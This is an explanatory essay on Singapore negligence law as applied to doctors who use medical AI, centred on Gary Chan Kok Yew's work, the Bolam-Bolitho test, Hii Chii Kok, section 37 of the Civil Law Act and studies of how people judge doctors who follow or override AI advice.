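# Gary Chan Kok Yew on the negligence standard of care for medical AI

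## Chan's question and the Singapore law behind it

Gary Chan Kok Yew is a law professor at Singapore Management University (SMU). He works mainly on health law and torts, the civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. Since 2019 he has written on how the tort of negligence applies to doctors and hospitals that use artificial intelligence. A person commits negligence by harming someone through failing to take the care the law requires.

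The work began as a paper for a two-day conference that Chan and his colleague Yip Man convened in Singapore in December 2019. According to *AI and Commercial Law*, a report of the event by the SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance, he spoke there on tort law and the use of AI in patient care. In his synopsis, which appears in the Centre's *Session 5*, he noted growing evidence that AI could outperform doctors at diagnosis, but also that AI still made errors. He then asked the question he has pursued since: "To what extent can medical doctors understand, evaluate or rely on AI?"

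Chan's answer, in the book chapter *Medical AI, standard of care in negligence and tort law* (2021), is that the ordinary fault-based rules on the standard of care are flexible enough to accommodate AI in healthcare. He also argues that vicarious liability (an employer's liability for an employee's wrong) and non-delegable duties (duties whose holder stays liable if the person given the task performs it carelessly) do not in themselves support making doctors and hospitals strictly liable (liable without fault). He wants the standard of care to balance efficiency, medical innovation, professional ethics and the patient's welfare. His position is consistent with the book's introduction, *AI, data and private law*, in which Chan and Yip (2021) presented private law as a first draft of regulation for new technology, without claiming that it is superior to legislation.

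His later work is more tentative about outcomes. In *Untangling the legal web*, a 2023 interview with SMU City Perspectives, Chan considered whether a doctor would be negligent for accepting an erroneous AI recommendation, or for rejecting a recommendation and injuring the patient with a different treatment. He said the answer was unclear and would depend on the doctor's basis for the decision. His most recent article on the subject, *AI in healthcare* (2026, first published online in August 2025), examines how regulatory guidelines may inform the standard of care that judges apply.

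### What the patient must prove

The elements of a negligence claim are the same with or without AI. In *Parvaty d/o Raju v National University Hospital (S) Pte Ltd* (2026), Justice Mavis Chionh of the Singapore High Court set out that the claimant must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it through an act or omission that fell below the required standard, and that the breach caused the injury or loss. Chan's article also covers remoteness of damage (whether the harm is too distant a consequence for the law to compensate) and defences.

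Most medical negligence cases, and Chan's chapter, centre on breach, that is, what standard of care the law required and whether the doctor fell below it. Nobody seriously disputes that a doctor owes a patient a duty of care. Causation can defeat a claim even where the doctor was careless, because the patient may have suffered the same harm anyway.

The general standard is that a doctor must show the skill of a reasonable and competent doctor. This is hard to apply because competent doctors often disagree. English judges developed a more specific test for cases where they do, and Singapore adopted it. The leading modern account is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien and another* (2017), in which Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for five judges, restated the test and then narrowed its scope.

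The first half comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 English case. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The supporting opinion need not be the majority or orthodox view. The Menon court justified this tolerance on the grounds that it would be presumptuous for a judge to settle a genuine controversy that the experts could not, and unfair to hold a doctor liable for a view that colleagues reasonably shared.

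The second half, the Bolitho addendum, takes its name from a later decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It has two stages:

1. The judge asks whether the experts who hold the supporting opinion directed their minds to the comparative risks and benefits. An expert who overlooked a relevant risk, or who offers only a bare assertion, fails here.
2. The judge asks whether the experts reached a defensible conclusion. The opinion must be internally consistent, and it must not contradict proven facts outside it.

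A widespread practice can fail the addendum. If medical advances have made a method unreasonable, a doctor who uses it will, in the court's words, "find no safety in numbers", even if many other doctors still use it. The judges expected this to be rare, and told trial courts to be cautious before calling a competent expert's opinion illogical, because an apparent flaw may only reflect the judge's imperfect grasp of medicine.

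The combined Bolam-Bolitho test applies to other professionals as well as doctors. Commentators, including Chan, had read an earlier Singapore decision, *Gunapathy* (2002), as confining the test to medicine. In his textbook on Singapore tort law, Chan pointed out that later courts had applied it to other professionals. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought *Gunapathy* was more open to interpretation, but agreed with him that limiting the test to medicine would be a troubling inconsistency and that later cases, including one about auditors, had superseded any such limit.

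### Two scans that disagreed

The patient in *Hii Chii Kok* was Clement Hii, a Malaysian businessman with a slow-growing neuroendocrine tumour (one that arises from hormone-producing cells) in his right lung. In July 2010 his doctor referred him to the National Cancer Centre of Singapore for a Gallium PET/CT scan to find out whether other nodules in his lungs were also neuroendocrine tumours. The scan uses a radioactive tracer that binds to receptors abundant in neuroendocrine tumour cells, so areas with many receptors light up.

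The Gallium scan lit up in two places in Hii's pancreas, one in the head and one in the body, but the accompanying CT images showed no definite mass at either. An MRI scan the next day showed a normal pancreas. The physician who had performed the Gallium scan told Hii that such discrepancies were not uncommon, since PET imaging shows how cells function and MRI shows anatomy. He also warned of "a significant amount of uncertainty".

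The centre's tumour board, a panel of five doctors from different specialties, discussed the case on 29 July. They believed the lesions were real despite the negative scans, and favoured removing the one in the body of the pancreas. They were less sure about the one in the head of the pancreas, which might be a tumour or hyperplasia, an accumulation of normal cells. Removing it would require a Whipple procedure, a major operation that takes out the head of the pancreas and parts of neighbouring organs. The alternative was to wait six months and scan again, at the risk that a tumour would spread in the meantime.

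Hii's surgeon, Lucien Ooi, had performed more than 250 pancreatic operations. He told Hii by email that it would be hard for anyone to be conclusive about either lesion, that waiting was an option but carried a risk, and that if one was removed the other should be too. Hii agreed within about fifteen minutes. During the operation on 16 August, an ultrasound scan again showed no tumour, but Ooi felt two hardened areas where the Gallium scan had lit up, and he went ahead. Laboratory examination of the tissue later pointed to hyperplasia, which is not cancer, in both places. Hii had lost part of his pancreas, and he then suffered life-threatening complications and needed more surgery.

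He sued the surgeon and the centre for negligent diagnosis and advice, and for negligent care after the operation. He lost on every point, at trial and on appeal. Although the diagnosis was wrong, the trial judge found that the Gallium scan was the tool of choice for this type of tumour, that CT and MRI scans often missed the smaller ones, and that leading experts supported the doctors' conclusion with logical and defensible opinions.

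The case did not involve AI, but a doctor using a diagnostic algorithm could face a similar problem. One instrument gave a strong signal, another contradicted it, and the doctors had to decide how far to trust each. The case suggests that a court would examine the quality of that decision rather than treat the eventual error as proof of fault.

### Diagnosis, advice and treatment

Until 2017, Singapore judges applied the Bolam-Bolitho test to everything a doctor did. *Gunapathy* had followed a majority of the House of Lords in *Sidaway* (1985), where Lord Diplock described the doctor's duty as a single comprehensive one that judges should not divide. In 2017, the Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that the doctor has one overarching duty but found it artificial to measure all of it with one test. It separated diagnosis, advice and treatment according to how passive the patient is in each.

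In diagnosis, the patient describes symptoms and undergoes tests, while the doctor decides what information to gather and what it means. In treatment the patient is even more passive, and in surgery often unconscious. Medical advice is different because the patient has to choose. Hii's counsel gave the example of an elderly person with late-stage cancer and a poor prognosis even under aggressive treatment. That person should decide whether to fight the disease or accept palliative care, and the doctor should provide the information needed to make that choice. A test based only on what other doctors would have disclosed does not take the patient's view into account.

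The judges called these "aspects" of care rather than "stages" because they overlap and recur. Ooi was still diagnosing when he felt the pancreas by hand during the operation, and a patient needs advice before an invasive diagnostic procedure starts. The same consultation can therefore fall under two standards at once, and the court admitted that applying them might not be straightforward.

In Hii Chii Kok, the Singapore Court of Appeal replaced the Bolam-Bolitho test for medical advice with a more patient-centred disclosure test, but kept the old test for diagnosis and treatment. Parliament has since put the standard for advice into statute. Section 37 of the Civil Law Act has governed medical advice since 1 July 2022, as the law firm Kennedys' *A healthcare professional's duty to advise* explains.

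### Should doctors judge doctors?

The court kept it there for reasons that are directly relevant to new technology. Medical knowledge is always changing, so legitimate disagreement is normal, and a diagnosis may still be uncertain when treatment has to begin. A judge without medical training is poorly equipped to resolve such disputes. A stricter test might also push doctors toward the most established methods, whether or not they work best, and toward defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests and treatments more for legal safety than for the patient's good. The judges added that truly novel areas of practice may not yet have an orthodox view, which is one reason the law does not require doctors to follow one.

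Chan relies on this feature when he calls the law flexible. He told SMU City Perspectives that Singapore's negligence law leaves room for innovations that a responsible body of medical peers accepts. In the same interview he conceded that peer opinion on medical AI was hard to anticipate while its use was still new, which matters because a test that relies on peer opinion works poorly until peers have formed one.

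An older complaint about the Bolam test, which the Singapore Court of Appeal called the strongest, is that doctors end up judging doctors. A defendant can usually find a sympathetic expert, perhaps one at the fringe of the profession, and if the judge must defer to that expert, doctors are nearly immune from liability. Australian courts found this persuasive enough to abandon the test altogether, although legislation later restored it for diagnosis and treatment.

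Menon and his colleagues thought abolishing the Bolam test "unnecessarily radical". They replied that judges have more power under the test than its critics suppose. In their view, the test is only a proxy for what a reasonable and competent doctor would do, and judges should apply it with that purpose in mind. Before considering whether to defer to a body of opinion, the judge decides whether it exists and whether the expert is credible and has described it accurately. An opinion that is sound in general may be useless if it does not address the circumstances the doctor faced. The judge always decides questions of fact, such as whether a nodule was scar tissue or a tumour. Critics had also said that courts paid only lip service to the Bolitho addendum, and Menon and his colleagues answered that any such practice should stop.

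That reply meets the part of the objection about partisan experts and opinions that miss the point. It does less about a sincere minority view that is coherent and consistent with the facts, and the court acknowledged that a fringe opinion will not necessarily fail the addendum. A patient harmed by a doctor who followed such a view will probably lose. The judges accepted that outcome for the sake of the freedom that other doctors and later patients gain.

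In *Parvaty*, decided in January 2026, the Singapore High Court took the Bolam-Bolitho test for diagnosis and treatment from *Hii Chii Kok*. Because the High Court must follow the Court of Appeal, the decision confirms that the test is current but adds no new argument for it. The claim arose from the above-knee amputation of a woman with diabetes, kidney failure and severe vascular disease, and it failed. One complaint was that the hospital should not have put her leg in a plaster support, but her side's only expert agreed in cross-examination that this was a matter for orthopaedic surgeons and outside his field. Justice Chionh also restated that judges look only at facts known at the time of the events, and that they give less weight to the number of experts on each side than to the consistency and logic of what the experts say.

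### Malaysia

Chan's chapter also covers Malaysia, where the Bolam test has been less settled. Arumugam and Nair trace the doubt about its continued use there to the long litigation in *Foo Fio Na v Dr Soo Fook Mun*. Some readers took the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, to have rejected the test in that case for every aspect of medical care. Kumaralingam Amirthalingam (2015), in *Medical Negligence and Patient Autonomy*, could therefore describe Malaysian courts as largely rejecting *Bolam* while Singapore's went on applying it. That contrast is now out of date. Singapore stopped using the test for medical advice in 2017. In the same year the Malaysian Federal Court, in *Zulhasnimar*, kept it for diagnosis and treatment but held doctors to a more patient-centred standard when they warn of risks.

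## When a doctor follows or overrides an AI recommendation

Chan's two questions from 2023 concern doctors who may be sued either for accepting a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a recommendation and causing harm with a different treatment. He left both open in his interview with SMU City Perspectives because the answers would depend on the doctor's reasons and on the views of medical peers.

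Doctors worry about the same dilemma. The legal publisher Mondaq reported that Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that supports doctors facing claims, has called for law reform because of it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the software.

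### Four outcomes

Cases in which a doctor follows a correct AI recommendation or overrides a wrong one will rarely reach a court, because the patient usually suffers no injury from the choice, and without injury there is no claim. The doctor may still have been careless, for example by accepting every output of a good tool without thinking. Such a doctor will be right most of the time, and nobody will sue until the tool makes a mistake.

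Suppose an AI tool reads a scan as clear, the doctor follows it and sends the patient home, and the patient has a tumour. Under the Bolam-Bolitho test, the error alone does not decide whether the doctor was negligent. The judge would first establish what the doctor knew that day, including the patient's symptoms, the tool's output and its known error rates. The judge would then ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have sent the patient home on that information. If so, the judge would apply the Bolitho addendum, asking whether the experts who supported that decision had weighed the danger of a missed tumour against the burden of more tests, and whether their conclusion was defensible. An expert's conclusion would not be defensible if it treated the tool as reliable for every patient despite a warning in its instructions of poor results in some.

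Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reached a similar view of English law. She thinks a doctor who relies on an officially endorsed tool starts within the bounds of reasonable practice, but can leave them by using the tool outside its intended scope, ignoring the limits in its manual, or relying on it for a group of patients on whom nobody has validated it. She accepts that the doctor may have a defence if the tool fails in a way that nobody could have known about at the time.

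If the doctor overrides the tool and is wrong, the judge would go through the same steps, but the evidence would centre on the doctor's reasons for disagreeing. In Berz's view, departing from an endorsed tool is not negligent in itself, but the doctor needs a clinically reasoned explanation. The nearest Singapore precedent favours the doctor. Clement Hii's surgeon operated although three kinds of scan had shown no tumour. He was wrong about the tumour, but he won because he had a fourth scan, the feel of the pancreas and expert support. A doctor who rejected an AI warning out of a general dislike of computers would have no comparable evidence.

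In *Hii Chii Kok*, the Singapore Court of Appeal said that judges should be slow to blame a surgeon for a decision made quickly when a complication arises, but that a technique chosen in advance may deserve no special latitude. By that reasoning, a surgeon who dismisses an AI alert during a sudden bleed should get more latitude than one who dismissed the AI's surgical plan a week earlier. Even a careless override will not lead to liability if the rejected treatment would have done the patient the same harm.

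### What a flag is worth

In an invented example of what "grounds" means in practice, 20 of 1,000 patients who have a scan have cancer. An AI tool that reads the scans flags 90% of the patients who have cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Clear | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

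Only 18 of the 116 people flagged have cancer, or about 16%. Most of the tool's alarms are false, even though it is "90% accurate" in both usual senses, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1. Berz gives a similar example for mammograms. With a disease rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a positive result means roughly a 9% chance of cancer, but a doctor may well tell the patient it is 90% or more. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

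The example also shows that outcomes are a poor guide to fault. Overriding every flag would be indefensible because the doctor would miss 18 cancers, even though the decision would be right for 98 of the 116 flagged patients. A doctor who accepted every clear result would be wrong about two of 884 patients, but might have taken proper care with both.

Before acting on a flag, a reasonable doctor would need to know roughly how common the disease is among similar patients and how often the tool raises false alarms. The doctor would also have to match the response to the odds. A 16% chance of cancer justifies another scan or a biopsy, but not removing an organ. Before relying on a clear result, the doctor would need to know how many cancers the tool misses and whether anything about the patient raises the risk of cancer.

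Chan told SMU City Perspectives that the law would probably not require doctors to understand the intricacies of an AI model, and that what mattered was their awareness of its reliability "for the intended use". Berz distinguishes tools that improve diagnosis from tools that mainly speed up the work, such as software that sorts a radiologist's queue. She considers reliance on the second kind riskier. A doctor who treats a scan as normal because a sorting tool didn't flag it is using the tool for diagnosis, which is not its intended use.

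### Common practice and the individual patient

The figures change if the patient has symptoms and a family history, and 200 in 1,000 such patients have cancer. If the tool performs equally well on these 1,000 patients, it flags 260, of whom 180 (69%) have cancer, and clears 740, of whom 20 have cancer. The chance that a clear result is wrong rises from about 1 in 442 to 1 in 37.

Suppose the doctor sent this patient home on a clear result, and expert witnesses testify that their colleagues routinely trust the tool. That testimony may be true, and the practice may be sound for the first group, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held at paragraph 106 of *Hii Chii Kok* that a sound general opinion may not settle the individual case. The court compared this to driving, where the duty not to speed allows different speeds on wet and dry roads. A judge could therefore accept that trusting the tool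 is generally good practice and still find that the evidence doesn't settle whether this doctor should have trusted it for this patient.

I expect this to matter more for AI than for most medical evidence, because people usually describe an AI tool's merits using averages over thousands of patients.

 

### Can an opinion about opaque AI be logical?

The Bolitho addendum requires supporting experts to have weighed risks and benefits, but it is not obvious how they can do so when an AI tool is opaque and none of them knows why it produced its answer. Berz argues that nobody can meaningfully estimate a system's risk in the individual case without access to its data, design and calibration.

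Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown how often the drugs help and harm patients. Similarly, the calculations above needed only the tool's error rates and the frequency of the disease, which can be measured without knowing how the tool works. Berz anticipates the comparison with drugs and answers that doctors can trust a drug because it has met clear standards of safety and efficacy, while regulatory approval of AI does not yet give the same assurance. A tool trained on old health records may also do badly with unusual patients. These objections are serious, but they apply to any badly tested tool, including one whose reasoning is easy to follow. An expert who relies on good trials in similar patients should be able to satisfy the addendum even if the tool is opaque.

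Opacity is a bigger problem when the doctor disagrees with the tool, because the doctor cannot find out whether it has detected something real or made a mistake. Berz would therefore not impose a duty to follow a recommendation that the doctor cannot question, so opacity helps the doctor who overrides more than the doctor who follows. When the stakes are high and the tool gives no discernible rationale, she thinks a doctor may even have a duty to investigate further before relying on it. If conventional tests then confirm the output, reliance is reasonable even if the tool remains opaque.

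Partial explanations create their own risks. Some imaging tools produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If a highlighted region does not fit the suspected diagnosis, a doctor who fails to check has missed a warning that would not have been available with a fully opaque tool.

### Before peers have a view

A new tool may have no body of medical opinion supporting its use. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that if the evidence does not prove a supporting body of opinion, the defendant fails the Bolam test and the judge does not go on to the Bolitho addendum. Read strictly, this would make every early user of a tool negligent whenever it caused harm, which is hard to reconcile with the judges' wish to encourage innovation.

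A judge could address this problem in two ways, though no Singapore judgment discussed here has applied either to AI. The first is to seek expert opinion on the clinical decision instead of the tool. Experts who have never used the software can still say whether a patient with these symptoms and test results needed a biopsy. The second draws on the court's description of the Bolam test as a proxy for what a reasonable and competent doctor would do. Where the test gives no answer, a judge could apply that underlying standard directly and ask whether the doctor checked the tool's evidence, watched for errors and kept conventional tests in reserve. The second approach is less certain because the court also reasoned that a competent doctor would only do what some responsible body of doctors would do.

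Official guidance may fill part of the gap. In March 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Health and Health Sciences Authority released AIHGle 2.0, a revision of their 2021 guidelines on AI in healthcare. In Synapxe's *Hospitals in Singapore cite AI model capable of predicting diabetic kidney disease*, Bee Yong Mong, who heads endocrinology at Singapore General Hospital, said that medical AI must keep a "human in the loop". The kidney disease model's risk scores serve only as references, and doctors make the final treatment decision based on their clinical experience and the patient's condition.

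A doctor who works this way will usually have reasons to show a judge. But the principle settles only who decides, not how much weight the doctor should give a score that contradicts the examination. A doctor who signs off every output is a human in the loop in name only. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co explains how an expert group's statement applies to clinical negligence. The firm concludes that the Bolam test still applies, and that clinicians must both understand the technology and use their own professional judgment.

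### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

Chan's questions assume that the doctor consulted the tool, but a patient might complain that the doctor never did. In 2019 the American law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require using machines in some areas of diagnosis once they were demonstrably better than people.

Berz disagrees that better average performance is enough. She would recognise a duty to use a tool only where it has regulatory approval, the endorsement of a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for England's health service), and enough transparency for doctors to judge its scope and limits. She would then expect doctors to use the tool or explain why not. Good reasons include that the tool was unavailable, that it was not designed for that patient, or that the patient refused, but unease alone would not be enough. Citing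 Chan's chapter, she adds that professional custom could eventually replace formal endorsement, though she thinks most fields are far from that point.

Berz argues less convincingly that the patient would have to prove that the tool was better than the particular doctor being sued, since a tool may outperform the average doctor without outperforming that one. But the standard of care is objective, and Berz herself explains that this spares judges from tailoring duties to each defendant's experience. An average doctor could not escape liability by claiming to be exceptional. A doctor who really is exceptional might have a point, and the Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether special expertise should adjust the standard.

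In Singapore, the Bolam-Bolitho test could produce a duty to use AI without any new rule. Going without a tool would become negligent when no responsible body of doctors still supported it, or when their support no longer made sense. If doctors working alone found 15 of the 20 cancers in the first invented group and the tool found 18, an expert defending working alone would have to explain why three more cancers per 1,000 patients were not worth finding. The expert might have a good answer, such as the harm from extra biopsies or a lack of testing on local patients, but an expert who had never considered the question would fail the first stage of the addendum. English judges have already reasoned like this about older technology. Berz cites *Marriott* (1999), where a small chance of very serious harm made it illogical not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests.

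A doctor cannot use a tool that the hospital has not bought. Counsel, a magazine for British barristers, notes that defendants may argue that courts should not review how a health service spends a limited budget.

### How people judge these doctors

There are still too few real cases to show how courts treat doctors who use AI, so researchers have run experiments with hypothetical ones. Most of the participants were lay people acting as jurors. Judges decide negligence claims in Singapore, so the results are only indirectly relevant to its law.

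Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and she always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

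| The doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, their ratings of accepting and rejecting it did not differ significantly. The two middle rows give the most useful comparison, because the patient received a nonstandard dose in both and only the AI's recommendation differed. US adults and German physicians rated the decision significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose, but German adults did not.

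The physicians' answers are the most relevant to Singapore, since the rating question resembles the Bolam test and Singapore judges hear evidence from doctors. But the answers differ greatly from trial evidence, because the physicians came from four academic hospitals and read a single story, and nobody cross-examined them on their logic.

Two American experiments looked at doctors who override a correct AI warning. In the first, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

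Some of that increase is reasonable. The doctor knew about the flag at the time, and in the invented example above, a flag raised the chance of cancer from 2% to 16%. A judge would also expect more care after one. But participants may also have assumed that AI is nearly always right. When Bernstein's team told them how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the case where both the doctor and the AI had missed the bleed fell from a half to a third. A doctor in Singapore would want the tool's error rates in evidence too, because experts need them to show that they weighed the risks.

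The second experiment, published in March 2026, varied when and how often the radiologist read the scan. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The error and the injury were the same, so the jurors were responding to the care the radiologist had taken, as a Singapore judge should. A second reading takes time, however, and Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that fear of disagreeing with AI also leads to patient anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

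## What a patient must be told about the use of AI

A doctor can use an AI tool carefully and still tell the patient too little about it. Singapore law treats that failure as a matter of medical advice, which has had its own standard of care since *Hii Chii Kok*. Chan's chapter on medical AI appeared after that decision but before section 37 took effect.

### Why judges stopped leaving advice to doctors

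Under the Bolam-Bolitho test, a doctor could withhold almost any information as long as some colleagues would have done the same. How often an operation injures people is a medical question, but whether a patient would want to know about the injury before agreeing depends partly on that patient's worries and priorities. The Singapore Court of Appeal pointed out that judges regularly assess such things in ordinary cases, so they had less reason to defer to doctors about advice than about diagnosis or treatment.

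That had seemed acceptable in 1957, when doctors might leave out a risk so that the patient would accept the treatment they thought best. By 2017 the Singapore Medical Council's ethical code required doctors to respect a patient's wish for information. The judges recognised that patients may be frightened and may give a risk too much or too little weight. They wanted a balance between the patient's autonomy and welfare.

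The surgeon, the cancer centre and the Attorney-General all asked the court to keep the old test. The Attorney-General had intervened because of the possible effect on healthcare costs. Edwin Tong, counsel for the surgeon, argued that the test already protected patients, since no reasonable body of doctors in Singapore could ignore the ethical code. The judges replied that everyone agreed doctors must share information, and that his argument did not address the dispute, which was about who decides how much is enough.

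### The three stages

The court started from *Montgomery*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision about a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. There was a 9% to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck in a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not discuss this risk with her, because she thought the chance of grave harm was small and that most women told of the risk would choose a caesarean. The shoulders got stuck, and the baby suffered severe disabilities. The Supreme Court found the doctor negligent and held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

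The Hii Chii Kok disclosure test adapts that rule in three stages:

1. The patient identifies the missing information and shows that it was relevant and material, either to a reasonable patient in the same position or to this patient for reasons the doctor knew or had reason to believe.
2. The judge asks whether the doctor had the information.
3. If the doctor had it, the doctor must justify withholding it.

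The first stage covers the risks and alternatives in *Montgomery* and also other matters, such as the diagnosis itself. The judge considers a risk's likelihood and severity together, so a probable minor injury and a rare paralysis may both be material. A doctor may leave out even a risk of death if it is remote enough. When a diagnosis is uncertain, the patient may need to know how uncertain it is, why, and whether further steps could resolve the uncertainty.

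A doctor who lacked the information cannot be liable at the second stage for failing to pass it on. The patient can still argue that the doctor should have found it out, but the judge treats this as a complaint about diagnosis or treatment and applies the Bolam-Bolitho test.

For the third stage, the court gave three non-exhaustive examples of when a doctor is justified in withholding information. The patient may have waived the right to hear more, an emergency may leave no time, or the information itself might seriously harm the patient (the "therapeutic privilege"). The judge decides whether the reason is good enough, and the Bolam-Bolitho test applies at this stage only in emergencies.

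Clement Hii complained of 14 omissions, including that nobody had told him that the Gallium scan was new, that doctors had used it on only 20 patients, or that only five of those uses were to diagnose pancreatic tumours. The judges held that a reasonable patient would not need these figures but would need to know the scan's limitations, especially that it could produce false positives. Hii also complained that nobody had told him that the lesions might not be tumours, or that the surgeon could have removed only one of them. These complaints were more serious and passed the first two stages, but the doctors' emails showed that they had told him both things, so the claim failed without reaching the third stage. The court added that he would also have lost under the old test. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much stricter the new test was.

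The ruling on the Gallium scan, a new diagnostic instrument, is still the part of the case most useful for AI. The judges considered the scan's novelty separately from its reliability. By the same reasoning, a patient who wasn't told how many times a hospital had run an algorithm would have a weak complaint, but one who wasn't told that its results were often wrong would have a much stronger one.

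### Parliament's replacement

Doctors' alarm about the law peaked in 2019, after a disciplinary tribunal punished a doctor, Lim Lian Arn, for failing to tell a patient about the possible complications of a routine steroid injection in the hand (Amirthalingam, 2021, *Medical Duty to Advise*). Doctors petitioned the Ministry of Health, warning that treatment would cost more and take longer if they had to mention every minor side effect. On appeal, the Court of Three Judges acquitted Lim and repeated that doctors need not convey every conceivable risk.

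By then the ministry had appointed a workgroup, which in November 2019 recommended a clear, patient-centric standard that ultimately rested on the opinion of a responsible body of doctors. Edwin Tong, the minister who introduced the bill (*Opening Speech For Second Reading Of The Civil Law (Amendment) Bill*, Tong, 2020), had represented the surgeon in *Hii Chii Kok* and won the case but lost the argument over the test. Malay Mail (2020) reported that the government also wanted to improve the Medical Council's disciplinary process after several high-profile cases.

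Section 37 of the *Civil Law Act 1909* (Singapore Statutes Online) came into force on 1 July 2022. It applies to individuals who practise a profession that provides medical advice, including registered doctors, dentists and oral health therapists. Tin and Cheng explain in *Medicine and the Law* that it does not change the judge-made law on diagnosis and treatment.

A professional meets the standard if a respectable body of medical opinion accepts the way he or she gave the advice as reasonable practice, and if that opinion is logical in the Bolitho sense. Subsection (2) then restricts which opinions count. The differences from the earlier test are easiest to see side by side:

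| | Hii Chii Kok disclosure test | Section 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The judge's view of what the patient needed | A respectable and logical body of medical opinion, which must meet the conditions below |
| Information for any patient | What a reasonable patient in that position would find relevant and material | What a person in the same circumstances would reasonably require to make an informed decision |
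| Information for this patient only | What the doctor knew, or had reason to believe, mattered to the patient | What the doctor knew or ought to have known mattered, from a concern the patient expressed or from records the doctor should have reviewed |
| Information the doctor lacked | A separate stage, which sends the complaint to the Bolam-Bolitho test | No separate stage |
| Silence | The doctor must justify it to the judge | Medical opinion can support it only with reasonable justification |

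Doctors may have to do more under the statute's reference to records than they did under the old law. In one of the statute's illustrations, a patient is unusually afraid of dry skin after knee surgery. She doesn't tell her surgeon, but a year earlier she had repeatedly questioned another doctor at the same hospital about it. Because the notes of that consultation show her concern, the surgeon should tell her about the risk. The 2017 judges had said that doctors have no open-ended duty to draw out a patient's concerns, and expected most such cases to depend on the patient's own questions.

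### Does the statute make things clearer?

Amirthalingam, who teaches law at the National University of Singapore, thinks it may have made them worse. He objects first that section 37 joins two incompatible tests. An expert doctor can say which risks are medically important, but has no special knowledge of what a patient would consider material. He also finds it hard to see how the requirement to weigh "comparative risks and benefits" applies to a decision about disclosure, unless the doctor is to judge whether the patient is better off not knowing.

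His second objection rests on the wording, under which medical opinion counts only if it *requires* the doctor to give the information that a person in the patient's circumstances would reasonably need. He therefore reads the patient-centred test as coming first, so doctors' opinion cannot excuse a failure to meet it. He concedes that this seems contrary to the aim of the reform. The workgroup wanted doctors' opinion to decide what was material, with the safeguard that an opinion would fail the test of logic if it ignored the patient's autonomy.

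The textual argument is strong because subsection (2) would have little effect if a respectable body of doctors could approve of withholding something the patient reasonably needed to know. This reading leaves medical opinion a smaller role, for example in how to phrase a risk or how much detail to give. Amirthalingam expects that the courts will have to settle the matter. In 2025 Kennedys still described the section as an attempt to balance the two earlier tests, and Tan and Gunasekaran, in *Understanding Section 37's Impact on the Duty to Advise*, reported "significant uncertainties" two years after it took effect.

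Amirthalingam also warns of heavier duties for doctors. Tong had assured Parliament that there were no "stupid questions" from patients and that doctors would have to address every question. Amirthalingam fears that this will encourage endless questioning and more complaints from patients who feel dismissed.

Chan is less persuasive when he says that the statute expressly excludes the therapeutic privilege. He relies on an illustration in which a doctor thinks a procedure is best for the patient and fears that hearing the risks would put the patient off. This does not "by itself" justify silence, but the Singapore Court of Appeal had already said much the same. According to Malay Mail, Dr Koh spoke in the parliamentary debate of an older patient who might refuse life-saving surgery out of fear or denial, and whose doctor might explain the need for it to the family instead. Whether section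 37 protects that doctor probably depends on how far fear has impaired the patient's ability to decide.

### Chan's advice to doctors and patients

Chan's own article on section 37, *Examining the new standard of care for medical advice* (Chan, 2023), concerns patients with mental health conditions. He describes the statutory standard as based on peer professional opinion, as the workgroup did. But he interprets the section with regard to the value of patient autonomy, patients' participation in decisions, the quality of communication between doctor and patient, and the scope of the therapeutic privilege.

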